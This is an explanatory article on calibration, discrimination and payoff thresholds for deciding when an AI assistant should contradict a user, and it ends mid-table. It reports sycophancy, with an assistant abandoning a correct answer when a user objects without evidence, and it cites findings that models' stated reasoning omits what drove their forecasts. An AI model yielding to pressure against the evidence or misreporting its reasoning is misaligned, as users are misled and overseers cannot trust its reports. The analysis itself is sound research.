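# Calibration and discrimination in deciding when an AI assistant should contradict its user

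## The choice between contradicting and deferring, and what a confidence score can tell

When a user tells an AI assistant that its answer is wrong, the assistant can *override* the user by stating its own answer against the user's, or *defer* by accepting or going along with the user's answer. Overriding concerns only what the assistant asserts, so an assistant that points out a wrong date in a letter and then types the date as the user asked has overridden the user and still followed the instruction.

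*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user asking an assistant for the capital of the United Kingdom. The assistant answers London. The user replies that this is completely false, and the assistant apologises, tells the user that they are right, and names Edinburgh. The user gives no source or argument, but the assistant drops a correct answer because of the objection. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell people what they seem to want to hear. Sycophancy also includes flattery and empty praise, but the form that matters for an override rule is giving way when the assistant is right.

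The opposite error is insisting when wrong. If the assistant had started with Edinburgh and repeated it after the user objected, its firmness would have been the problem. A developer can eliminate either error by accepting more of the other. For example, an assistant that never gives way is never sycophantic in this sense, but it stays wrong whenever the user's objection is right. The same model can also seem stubborn in one exchange and compliant in the next, because models put too much confidence in their first answer yet overreact when someone contradicts them, according to 2025 work by Kumaran and colleagues, cited by Alnasser and colleagues.

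A reply's tone is a poor guide to whether the model contradicted the user or deferred. Alnasser and colleagues ran 2,310 scripted challenges on each of 14 models and coded what happened to the original claim separately from how the reply treated the user. A third of the 32,340 replies contained an explicit apology, and in 59% of those the model kept its claim. Other replies fit neither label well. When users challenged advice, models referred the question to an outside authority, such as a doctor or a lawyer, in 28% of replies, compared with 6% for questions of fact. The choice between contradicting and deferring suits advice less well than it suits questions with one checkable answer.

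An *override rule* determines, case by case, whether the assistant contradicts the user or defers. It usually compares a threshold with a *confidence score*, a number from 0 to 1 that stands for the probability that the assistant's answer is correct. The right threshold depends on how harmful it is to contradict wrongly and to defer wrongly.

### What developers ask of their assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave, and both documents bear on disagreement. The 29 October 2026 edition of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, arranges its guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is honesty and transparency, which includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. By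 default the model should also approach questions objectively. A user may ask it to take a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish merely from what it thinks the user would like to hear. On a natural reading this covers the London case, where only the user's displeasure changed between the two answers.

The same edition limits how far the model may go in the other direction. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its warning against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model can raise overlooked consequences and help the user think again, but it should not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts. Mowshowitz puts this more bluntly, writing that the AI should warn people that they are being idiots and then let them be idiots. The passage is about choices more than facts, but it leaves room for an assistant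 to contradict a user while leaving the decision to them.

In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and should tell people things they may not want to hear. Anthropic calls deliberately vague answers meant to placate someone or avoid a controversy "epistemic cowardice" and counts them as breaches of honesty. Claude may carry out a request while saying that it disagrees. Because Claude talks with so many people at once, it should also be wary of promoting its own views and should respect users' right to reach their own conclusions.

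OpenAI said in October that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and the web page for Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* carries a similar warning about Claude. To build an override rule, a developer must also turn "good reason" to disagree into something a program can compute in each case. The confidence score is the obvious candidate.

### Where the score comes from

The confidence score that takes the least computation comes from the model's own token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every step it computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the model writing exactly that answer. This probability depends on the wording as well as the claim the user disputes. "London" and "It is London" make the same claim but split its probability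 between them, and a long answer tends to score lower than a short one for reasons unrelated to truth.

A developer can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works even when the developer can't access the model's internals, but the numbers are often inaccurate. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied models that forecast real-world events and found that their main model, a small one with eight billion parameters, was overconfident. They also found that its written reasoning only partly recorded what influenced its forecasts. In 23% of the high-impact cases, removing an influential news article from the prompt changed the forecast without a matching change in the reasoning. A stated number is part of the same written output, and they argue that it inherits the same distortions.

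Agreement among repeated samples gives a confidence score without asking the model about itself. The developer puts one question to the model many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and takes the share of replies that give the most common answer. Sarfati and colleagues drew ten answers to each of 296 questions at each of ten levels of randomness, for a total of 29,600 answers. That takes a lot of computation, though a working system would need only one level. The method also needs a way to decide which answers count as the same, since "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" are spelled differently but mean the same thing.

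Agreement among a model's repeated answers measures their stability, and a model that has firmly learned a falsehood will repeat it every time. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, base their proposal on this kind of signal. They want "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. They accept that the model will therefore still state some errors with full confidence. They call these honest mistakes, and think that only more knowledge will remove them.

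The remaining source of a confidence score is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. The developer trains the probe to tell apart answers already marked right or wrong, leaving the model unchanged. For each of two models from the GLM family, Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe on 11,835 answers, three to each of 3,945 questions, and tested it on 2,960 held-out answers. The probes' probabilities were far closer to the actual accuracy than the models' stated confidence was. However, a probe needs marked answers and access to the model's internals, which most customers of a commercial model lack. The experiments also tested forecasts that no user disputed, so the probes' advantage may not carry over in full to disagreements.

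The timing of a confidence score matters too, whatever its source. Once the user has objected, the model processes the objection as part of its input, which can shift the score even if the objection contains no evidence. A score taken before the objection avoids this effect, but it also doesn't reflect any good argument the user then makes.

### A thousand disagreements

Suppose a developer has collected 1,000 disagreements and later learned the correct answer to each. To keep the counting simple, exactly one side was right in each case, though in practice both can be wrong. The assistant was right in 450 of the 500 disagreements on topic X and 150 of the 500 on topic Y. The developer has two confidence scores to choose from. Score A is 0.6 in every case. Score B is 0.9 on topic X and 0.3 on topic Y.

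| | Disagreements | Assistant right | User right | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic X | 500 | 450 | 50 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Topic Y | 500 | 150 | 350 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | | |

A confidence score is *calibrated* if, for every value it takes, the fraction of answers that are correct equals that value. For example, six in ten answers given 0.6 should be correct. Score A is calibrated because it gives 0.6 to all 1,000 answers, and 600 of them are correct. Score B is also calibrated, because 450 of its 500 answers at 0.9 are correct and so are 150 of its 500 answers at 0.3. Calibration alone therefore gives the developer no reason to prefer either score.

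If a developer sets a threshold on score A, which is the same in all 1,000 cases, the assistant will override the user in all of them or in none. Always overriding gives 600 right answers and 400 cases of insisting when wrong, while always deferring gives 400 right answers and 600 cases of giving way when right. Score B differs between the topics, so the assistant can override on X and defer on Y, which gives 450 + 350 = 800 right answers. It still insists when wrong 50 times on X and gives way when right 150 times on Y, but total errors fall to 200.

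Unlike A, B has *discrimination*, the power of a score to separate the assistant's correct answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues, using the same number, point out that a constant score of 0.6 for a model that is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no discriminative power. B's discrimination is far from complete. The 50 wrong answers on topic X carry the same 0.9 as the 450 right ones, so a developer couldn't use the score to pick them out.

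Score A is an extreme case, but real scores can have the same weakness. Yona and colleagues point to several studies in which calibration and discrimination were only weakly correlated across confidence scores. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong on a quarter of questions. Reducing its errors to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers would mean also withholding 52% of its correct answers, because its confidence, though right on average, did not separate correct answers well from wrong ones.

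A score can also discriminate without being calibrated, as Sarfati and colleagues note. Suppose score B is rescaled to 0.99 on X and 0.8 on Y. The cases stay in the same order, so the score separates right answers from wrong as well as before. But a rule that overrides the user whenever confidence exceeds one half would now override everywhere, including on topic Y, where the user is right 70% of the time. The developer would get 600 right answers again, although the score could deliver 800. This fault is less serious than a lack of discrimination, because the developer can map the two values back to 0.9 and 0.3 once some outcomes are known. A score that is 0.6 for every case can't be repaired this way, since relabelling that value doesn't reveal which cases were on topic X.

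An assistant that said it was "about 60% sure" of every disputed answer, and was right about 60% of the time, would meet a demand for calibrated uncertainty alone. Anthropic also asks that Claude convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, which is stricter because it applies to each statement. This is close to what Yona and colleagues call faithful uncertainty, where the hedging in each answer matches the model's internal state. If the model is surer about topic X than topic Y, giving 60% for both violates Anthropic's condition. If its internal state is the same for both topics, the flat 60% is honest but doesn't help in choosing when to contradict the user and when to defer.

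*Multicalibration* requires calibration within each of many groups of cases specified in advance. If the groups are topics X and Y, score A fails on both, because it stays at 0.6 while the assistant is right 90% of the time on X and 30% on Y. It was calibrated overall only because its underestimate on X cancelled its overestimate on Y. Score B is calibrated within each topic, so it passes. In this case multicalibration also requires some discrimination, because a score that is accurate within both topics has to differ between them. If the assistant had been right 60% of the time on each topic, score A would have passed too, but it would have been as useless as before.

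The groups may overlap, and they need not be topics. A single disagreement can be on topic X, with a specialist and in Spanish, and a multicalibrated score must be calibrated in each of those groups. Calibration on one set of groups does not guarantee calibration on another. Suppose that 50 of the 500 disagreements on topic X were with specialists, and that the assistant was right in only 20 of those 50 and in 430 of the other 450. The total is still 450 out of 500, so score B remains perfectly calibrated on topic X. But it also gives 0.9 to the disagreements with specialists, in which the user is right three times out of five, and an assistant following a rule based on that score would contradict the user in all 50.

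## Working out when contradicting is worth it

The 800 right answers possible with score B are a fair measure of its worth only if the two kinds of error do equal harm, and often they don't. An assistant that talks a user out of a correct tax figure adds an error to the tax return, while one that accepts the user's wrong figure leaves the return as it was. A developer who considers the first error worse might value a correct override at +1, a wrong override at −2 and deferring at 0.

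Overriding the user brings +1 if the assistant's answer is correct and −2 if it is wrong, while deferring brings 0. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected payoff of overriding is p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, so the assistant should override when p exceeds 2/3. Overriding with an answer that has a 90% chance of being right gains 0.7 points on average, but with a 60% chance it loses 0.2, even though the answer is more likely right than wrong.

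Counting every deferral as 0 is a convenience. Deferring can do harm too, for instance when the user takes the assistant's agreement as confirmation of a mistake. To allow for this, let G be how much better overriding is than deferring when the assistant is right, and L how much worse it is when the assistant is wrong. Overriding pays when pG is larger than (1 − p)L, so the general threshold is

t = L / (G + L)

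With G = 1 and L = 2, the threshold is 2/3, as before. If the assistant loses a point for confirming a user's mistake, G rises to 2 and the threshold falls to 1/2.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in reverse in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They want test instructions to tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A threshold of 0.5 then goes with a penalty of 1, and 0.9 with a penalty of 9. (The paper lists 0.75 beside a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Ideally the penalty would reflect real harm, but they think this is impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They would accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold as long as the instructions state it. That may be good enough for a test, but in a working assistant a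 threshold of 0.9 means treating a wrong override as nine times as bad as a correct one is good, even if the developer never considered that ratio.

The developer can apply the threshold in a separate program or train the model to apply it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to answer or abstain according to a threshold stated in the prompt. An earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues had failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds. A separate program needs a usable confidence score, but the developer can change its threshold without retraining anything.

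### Payoffs for the thousand disagreements

Score A is always 0.6, which is below the 2/3 threshold, so the assistant defers all 1,000 times and its total is 0 points. Always overriding would total −200 points, because the 600 correct overrides would earn 600 and the 400 wrong ones would lose 800. With score B, the assistant overrides on topic X, where it earns 450 points and loses 100, and defers on topic Y, where overriding would have lost a net 550. Its total is +350 points. If it knew which of its answers were right, it would override only in those 600 cases and earn 600 points.

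If a wrong override loses only 1 point, the threshold drops to 1/2. Score A is now above the threshold, so the assistant always overrides and earns 600 − 400 = +200. With score B, it still overrides on X and defers on Y, and earns 450 − 50 = +400.

| | Wrong override costs 2 | Wrong override costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always override | −200 | +200 |
| Always defer | 0 | 0 |
| Score A | 0 | +200 |
| Score B | +350 | +400 |
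| Perfect knowledge | +600 | +600 |

The value of B's discrimination depends on the threshold. B's lead over A is widest, at 375 points, when a wrong override loses 1.5 points. The threshold is then 0.6, and with score A the assistant does equally badly whether it always overrides or always defers. If a wrong override loses more than 9 points, the threshold is above 0.9 and the assistant always defers with either score. If it loses less than 3/7 of a point, the threshold is below 0.3 and the assistant always overrides. At those extremes a developer would gain nothing from B, because every case falls on the same side of the threshold.

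### Adding a hedged reply

The assistant can also hedge by saying, "I had 1912 for this, but I'm not certain, so it may be worth checking." Suppose a hedge is worth +0.5 when the assistant's answer is right, because some users check and find their mistake, and −0.5 when the assistant's answer is wrong, because some users start to doubt their own correct answer. If the assistant is right with probability p, the expected value of hedging is 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p), or p − 0.5.

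Hedging beats deferring when p is above 0.5. Overriding beats hedging when 3p − 2 is larger than p − 0.5, which means p is above 0.75. The assistant should therefore defer below 0.5, hedge from 0.5 to 0.75 and override above 0.75. With score A, it now hedges in all 1,000 disagreements, and its total rises from 0 to 300 − 200 = +100. With score B, it never hedges because 0.9 and 0.3 are both outside the hedging range, so its total stays at +350.

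Hedging helps score A because a hedge keeps half the gain of a correct override but only a quarter of the loss of a wrong one. Hedging is therefore worthwhile at middling confidence, where overriding isn't, and a score with weak discrimination leaves many cases in that range. The benefit depends on hedging reducing the loss more than the gain. If a hedge were worth +0.5 when the assistant is right and −1 when it is wrong, it would break even at 2/3 confidence, as overriding does, and would never be the best reply. The values could shift that way if users hear "I'm not certain, but" as a polite contradiction.

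Even with the better ratio, hedging only partly makes up for weak discrimination. The 600 right answers get the same hedged reply as the 400 wrong ones, and the assistant earns 100 of the 600 points that perfect knowledge would bring. A developer also shouldn't make hedging the default, because hedging throughout topic X would earn 200 points, while overriding earns 350. The wording matters too, and Kalai and colleagues warn that exact probabilities can sound unnatural in conversation. They count hedging, leaving out details and asking questions among the ways to signal uncertainty.

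### The chance of being right once the user disagrees

In all of these rules, p is the probability that the assistant is right *given that the user disagrees*. It is usually lower than the assistant's accuracy on all questions. Users who do better than chance tend to agree with the assistant when it is right, so its errors make up a larger share of the disagreements than of all questions.

Take a question with two possible answers. The assistant is right with probability a, the user with probability u, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, so the probability that it is the assistant is

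a(1 − u) / [a(1 − u) + (1 − a)u]

Suppose the assistant is right on 80% of questions and the user on 70%. In 1,000 questions, the assistant alone is right 240 times and the user alone 140 times, so the assistant is right in 63% of their disagreements. If the user is instead right on 90%, the counts are 80 and 180, and the assistant is right in only 31%.

A developer who compared the assistant's 80% with the threshold of 2/3 would let it override both users. Over 1,000 questions, this would lose 40 points with the first user and 280 with the second. The assistant should instead hedge with the first and defer to the second. It should override only if it is right on more than 82% of questions against the first user and almost 95% against the second. A disagreement leaves the assistant's probability of being right unchanged only if the user guesses at random and is right half the time. A score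 that the developer calibrated on ordinary questions therefore needs correcting, but the shares in the running example don't because they already come from disagreements.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found a similar drop in real data. They combined ten datasets, with over 41,000 human decisions in all, in which people judged things like skin lesions, deepfakes and news headlines. The AI systems were right in 77% of cases overall. They correctly contradicted the person's own judgement in 21% of all cases and wrongly contradicted it in 13%, so they were right in about 62% of disagreements.

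In the same data, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and in 20% of those where it was wrong. If a developer cares only about the user's final answer, G is 0.34 and L is 0.20, which puts the threshold at about 0.37, well below 2/3. These people were receiving advice from an AI system, not arguing with a chat assistant, and a more persuasive assistant would probably raise both figures. Still, a developer who sets L at twice G should be able to name the extra harm, such as a lasting loss of trust.

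### Shared errors and missing facts

People and models tend to fail on the same questions, so their errors should not be assumed to be independent. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected human and model answers to 3,957 items, ranging from factual questions to spotting unsafe or deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The correlation between a human committee's errors and a model's was 0.41, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that both fail on exactly the same items. Between two models it was 0.60. For judging whether images offered as legal evidence were synthetic, *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between people and individual models, and 0.66 to 0.84 among the models. Prompting does little to change this. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested several strategies for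 making models' forecasting errors negatively correlated with people's, but only one of 12 combinations of strategy and task produced a negative correlation.

On two-option questions, when two parties tend to make the same errors, the more accurate one is right in a larger share of their disagreements. The assistant with 80% accuracy gets 100 more answers right per 1,000 than the user with 70%, however their errors overlap, but more overlap means fewer disagreements. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 380 questions and the assistant is right on 63% of them. At a correlation of 0.4, they disagree on about 233 and the assistant is right on 167, or 71%, which passes the threshold of 2/3. Against the user with 90% accuracy, the same correlation lowers the assistant's share from 31% to 20%. A developer who assumes independence would therefore make the assistant too reluctant to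 contradict the weaker user and too ready to contradict the stronger one.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the user and the assistant can disagree and both be wrong. On about 22% of items in Shi and colleagues' data, neither the committee nor the model, Anthropic's Sonnet, was right, though on some of these they may have given the same wrong answer. When both sides can be wrong, their chances of being right no longer add up to one, and the developer has to decide how many points to deduct for replacing one wrong answer with another. Suppose the assistant has a 50% chance of being right, the user 20%, and neither 30%. If there is no penalty for swapping errors, overriding is worth 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = +0.1 points. If the penalty is 2 points, the same as for overriding a correct answer, overriding is worth −0.5. The larger penalty suits a question about a drug dose, where a confident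 wrong answer might stop the user from looking further.

Sometimes the user knows a fact that the assistant lacks. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two yes-or-no facts determine which of four answers is correct. The model knows one fact and the expert knows the other, so each can narrow the answer to two candidates and is right half the time. No rule that chooses in advance whether the model or the expert answers can do better than 50%. If the expert tells the model the missing fact, the model is right every time. In a disagreement like this, the assistant should ask what the user knows. Asking takes the user's time, and Pugnana and colleagues prove that when the number of questions is limited, the best policy is to ask where the expected reduction in error is largest.

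### Comparing the assistant's chances with the user's

The problem of deciding whether to trust a model or a person on each case is called *learning to defer*. In the standard version, a system either answers a case or hands it to an expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the rule with the fewest errors defers exactly when the expert's chance of being right on that case is at least as high as the model's. If consulting the expert carries a penalty, the expert's advantage must exceed that penalty, as Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, showed for a small model that can pass cases to a larger one. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to experts whose reliability changes over time by using their reliability at the time of each decision.

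For two-option questions with equal stakes, this gives the same decisions as the override rule. The assistant is right in more than half of the disagreements exactly when it is more likely to be right than the user, however much their errors overlap. With unequal stakes, the developer also needs to know in what share of the disagreements the assistant is right. The timing also differs, because in learning to defer the system usually chooses before it sees the expert's answer. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that corrects an expert's forecast according to how far it lies from the model's own, but even this method decides whether to request the forecast before seeing it. An assistant facing an objection already has the user's answer and can use it as evidence. For example, a user who dates the French Revolution to 1989 has probably made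 a typing error.

Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that a threshold on the assistant's confidence alone works as well as the full comparison if the other party is equally reliable on every case, but can fail if the other party is a specialist. It fails in the 50 disagreements with specialists on topic X. With score B, the assistant overrides the specialists in all 50, gaining 20 points from the cases where it is right and losing 60 from the cases where it is wrong. Deferring to them would raise its total from +350 to +390. A score may also need separate calibration for users who are sure of themselves and users who aren't.

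The party that is weaker overall can still be the better choice in some cases. Kondadadi and Ortega (2026), in *L2D-Clinical*, tested two models on whether each of 500 sentences from medical case reports described a harmful drug reaction. A small specialised model was right on 94.8% and a general language model on 83.4%. When a classifier that predicted the specialised model's errors chose 7% of the sentences to pass to the general model, accuracy rose to 95.8%. Passing on a random 7% lowered it to 93.8%. The gain is only five sentences, so the comparison with random choice is better evidence than the gain itself.

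*Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (Warren and Dras, 2025) goes further by estimating the confidence of both models. Its classifier was trained to find cases where the smaller model is wrong and the larger one is right, and the system passed up to 42.5% fewer cases to the larger model. A developer of an override rule could likewise train it to find disagreements in which the assistant is right and the user is wrong.

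These rules are only as good as the estimates they use. In Shi and colleagues' data, the human committee was right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%, while picking the right side every time would have reached 78.0%. The researchers then tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human–model pairing. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points lower than always using the side that was more accurate overall. The confidence scores were not reliable enough for deciding which side to trust.

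A medical study had more success. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) compared an AI model with nine physicians at recognising signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung condition, in 414 chest X-rays from 115 patients. The researchers judged each physician, and the model, against the majority view of the other physicians.

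| | Share of X-rays | AI accuracy | Physician accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All X-rays | 100% | 84.7% | 80.8% |
| AI unsure | 20.8% | 59.6% | 69.8% |
| Physician unsure | 5.6% | 79.4% | 62.6% |

Physicians did better than the AI on the cases where it was unsure, and the AI did better on the cases where they were unsure. When the AI decided first and left its uncertain cases to a physician, accuracy rose to 86.9%. This matches the table, since a gain of ten points on a fifth of the X-rays adds about two points overall. When physicians decided first and left their uncertain cases to the AI, accuracy was only 82.4%, partly because they so rarely said they were unsure. The sample is small, and the margins of error for the AI-first strategy and the AI alone overlap. The physicians also never saw the AI's answers, so the study can't show how they would have responded to being contradicted.

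The AI and the physician disagreed on 22.9% of the X-rays. Each X-ray had only two possible labels, so the AI's 3.9-point lead in overall accuracy must come entirely from these cases. It was therefore right in about 59% of the disagreements, despite being right on almost 85% of all X-rays. That is enough to justify overriding the physician on an average disagreement if a wrong override does as much harm as a correct one does good. If a wrong override does twice as much harm, 59% is too low, and the AI would need a confidence score to identify the disagreements in which it should override the physician.

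## Testing calibration, and what a good result leaves unknown

An override threshold is a probability, so it works as intended only if the scores compared with it are accurate probabilities. If an assistant is right in just half of the cases it scores at 0.7, a rule with a threshold of 2/3 overrides in all of them and loses half a point per case on average. A developer can check for this with past answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

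### From scored answers to a calibration error

The developer lists each answer's confidence score next to its mark and sorts the answers into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. The developer then calculates each bin's average score and its accuracy, which is the share of its answers that are correct. A *reliability diagram* plots accuracy against average score, with one point per bin. If the score is calibrated, all the points are on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

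*Expected calibration error* (ECE) turns the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and score, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − average score_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. In the thousand disagreements, score A has one point at 0.6 and score B has two, at 0.9 and 0.3. All three points are on the diagonal, so both scores have an ECE of zero. The rescaled version of B, which gives 0.99 on topic X and 0.8 on topic Y, has gaps of 0.09 and 0.5. Each topic has half the cases, so the rescaled score's ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.295.

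ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, therefore also reports the average score minus the overall accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model. This difference can't replace ECE, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. If a developer swapped B's two values, giving 0.3 on X and 0.9 on Y, the average score would still equal the overall accuracy of 0.6, but the ECE would be 0.6.

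### How bins and sample size change the result

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose the score is 0.62 in cases where the assistant is right 70% of the time, and 0.68 in equally many cases where it is right 60% of the time. In a bin from 0.6 to 0.7, the average score and the accuracy are both 0.65, so the ECE is zero. With bins half as wide, it is 0.08. A rule that overrides the user when the score is above 2/3 would override in the cases where the assistant is right 60% of the time and defer in those where it is right 70% of the time, which is the reverse of what the threshold intends.

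Narrow bins have the opposite problem. With ten answers in a bin, accuracy can easily be off by 10 or 20 points by chance. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so these errors add up. A perfectly calibrated score spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a measured ECE of about 0.03 on 1,000 answers in ten bins, and about 0.1 in a hundred bins.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this effect by simulating models whose true calibration they knew. With 200 answers and 15 bins, the usual method regularly gave large error estimates for a perfectly calibrated model. They needed more than 10,000 answers to detect a true error of two percentage points, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above ten points. They used a version of ECE that squares the gaps, so the figures won't carry over exactly to ordinary ECE,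 but a developer with 1,000 disagreements should still expect to detect gross miscalibration and miss small errors.

The number of bins can be set by a rule of thumb. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an optimal number that grows with the cube root of the sample size. The cube root of 1,000 is 10, but the result gives only the rate of growth, not the exact number of bins. The bias shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes eight times as many answers. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a different formula, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 answers, and puts the same number of answers in each bin. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with equally full bins than with equally wide ones, since models' scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale.

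Stated confidence scores are especially likely to cluster on a few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. With scores this clustered, most bins of equal width are nearly empty, and bins with equal numbers of replies would have to split identical scores. It is simpler to give each common value its own bin. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this would show the main fault. The model reported 100 on 68% of questions but was right on only 79% of those. If its accuracy were the same in disagreements with the user, a rule with a threshold of 0.9 would override the user whenever the model reported 100, even though it should defer, because 79% is below the threshold.

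To judge how much of a measured ECE is noise, the developer can keep the scores and simulate the outcomes, counting an answer scored 0.7 as correct with probability 0.7. Repeating this many times gives the range of ECEs that a perfectly calibrated score would produce with the same bins and sample size. A measured ECE inside that range is not evidence of miscalibration.

### Why a constant score has no calibration error

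Even with unlimited data, ECE would not distinguish score A from score B. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) give the general argument in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. If a score always equals the model's overall accuracy, as score A does, every answer falls into one bin, with no gap between score and accuracy.

The argument holds only if overall accuracy stays the same. If 80% of disagreements were on topic X instead of half, the assistant would be right in 78% of them, and score A's ECE would rise to 0.18. Score B's would stay at zero as long as accuracy within each topic did not change. Calibration is therefore a property of a score on a particular set of questions, as Matta and colleagues stress. In the extreme case, any score above zero would look overconfident if a developer tested it only on answers the model got wrong.

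A model can also become better calibrated while its confidence becomes less informative. Matta and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a version trained further on human feedback, using agreement among sampled answers as the confidence score. Calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC, a measure of discrimination on which 0.5 is chance, also fell, from 0.591 to 0.498. They used only 200 questions, and the first model was already close to chance, so the size of the drop in AUROC is uncertain. A developer who measured only calibration would have counted the new version as an improvement.

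### Splitting the Brier score

The *Brier score* does distinguish A from B. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer scored at 0.9 has a squared difference of 0.01 if correct and 0.81 if wrong, so a lower Brier score is better. Score A gets (600 × 0.16 + 400 × 0.36) / 1,000 = 0.24, and score B gets 0.15.

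In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split this number into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* is the average squared gap between score and accuracy in each bin, so zero is best, despite the name. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is larger when accuracy differs more between bins. *Uncertainty* is the overall accuracy times one minus that accuracy, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It doesn't depend on the score.

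Score A has one bin, whose accuracy is the overall accuracy of 0.6, so its resolution is zero. Score B's bins have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.3, each 0.3 away from the overall accuracy, so its resolution is 0.3² = 0.09.

| Score | On X | On Y | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
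| B rescaled | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.129 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.279 |
| B swapped | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

The total Brier score alone can mislead a developer into keeping A, because the rescaled B scores worse. But the rescaled B has all of B's resolution, and relabelling its two values would lower its score to 0.15, while no relabelling can bring A's below 0.24.

The swapped B also has the same resolution, even though its higher value marks the topic on which the assistant is usually wrong. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that resolution ignores direction, so a score that is 0 for every correct answer and 1 for every wrong one has the highest possible resolution. A developer should therefore also check that the reliability diagram slopes upwards.

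Brier scores are comparable only on the same set of answers, because their uncertainty term changes with accuracy. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, assigning every answer a confidence of 0.95 gives a Brier score of 0.0475. That is far better than B's 0.15, even though a constant confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

The three parts add up exactly only if all the scores within each bin are equal, as they are here. For real scores, the mismatch is usually small. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used ten bins and found a mismatch of at most 0.001 for a probe's scores and 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence, which varied more within bins. In both model families it tested, the probe had almost no reliability error and a higher resolution than stated confidence, so better calibration was only part of its advantage.

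### Three signals with similar calibration

Real confidence scores can also have similar ECEs and very different resolution. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared three signals in five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For the verbal signal, the model chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers converted to a number. The behavioural signal was agreement among ten sampled answers. The internal signal came from a probe that read the model's activations before it began to answer. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets, three on facts and three on mathematics, and the researchers kept a fifth of these questions for testing.

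Over all the test questions, ECE was 0.036 for the verbal signal, 0.037 for the internal one and 0.043 for the behavioural one. The differences were within sampling error. However, not every signal was available for every question, so these figures partly compare different questions. On the 842 test questions with all three signals, the results were:

| Signal | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 15 bins | Resolution | Brier score |
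|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
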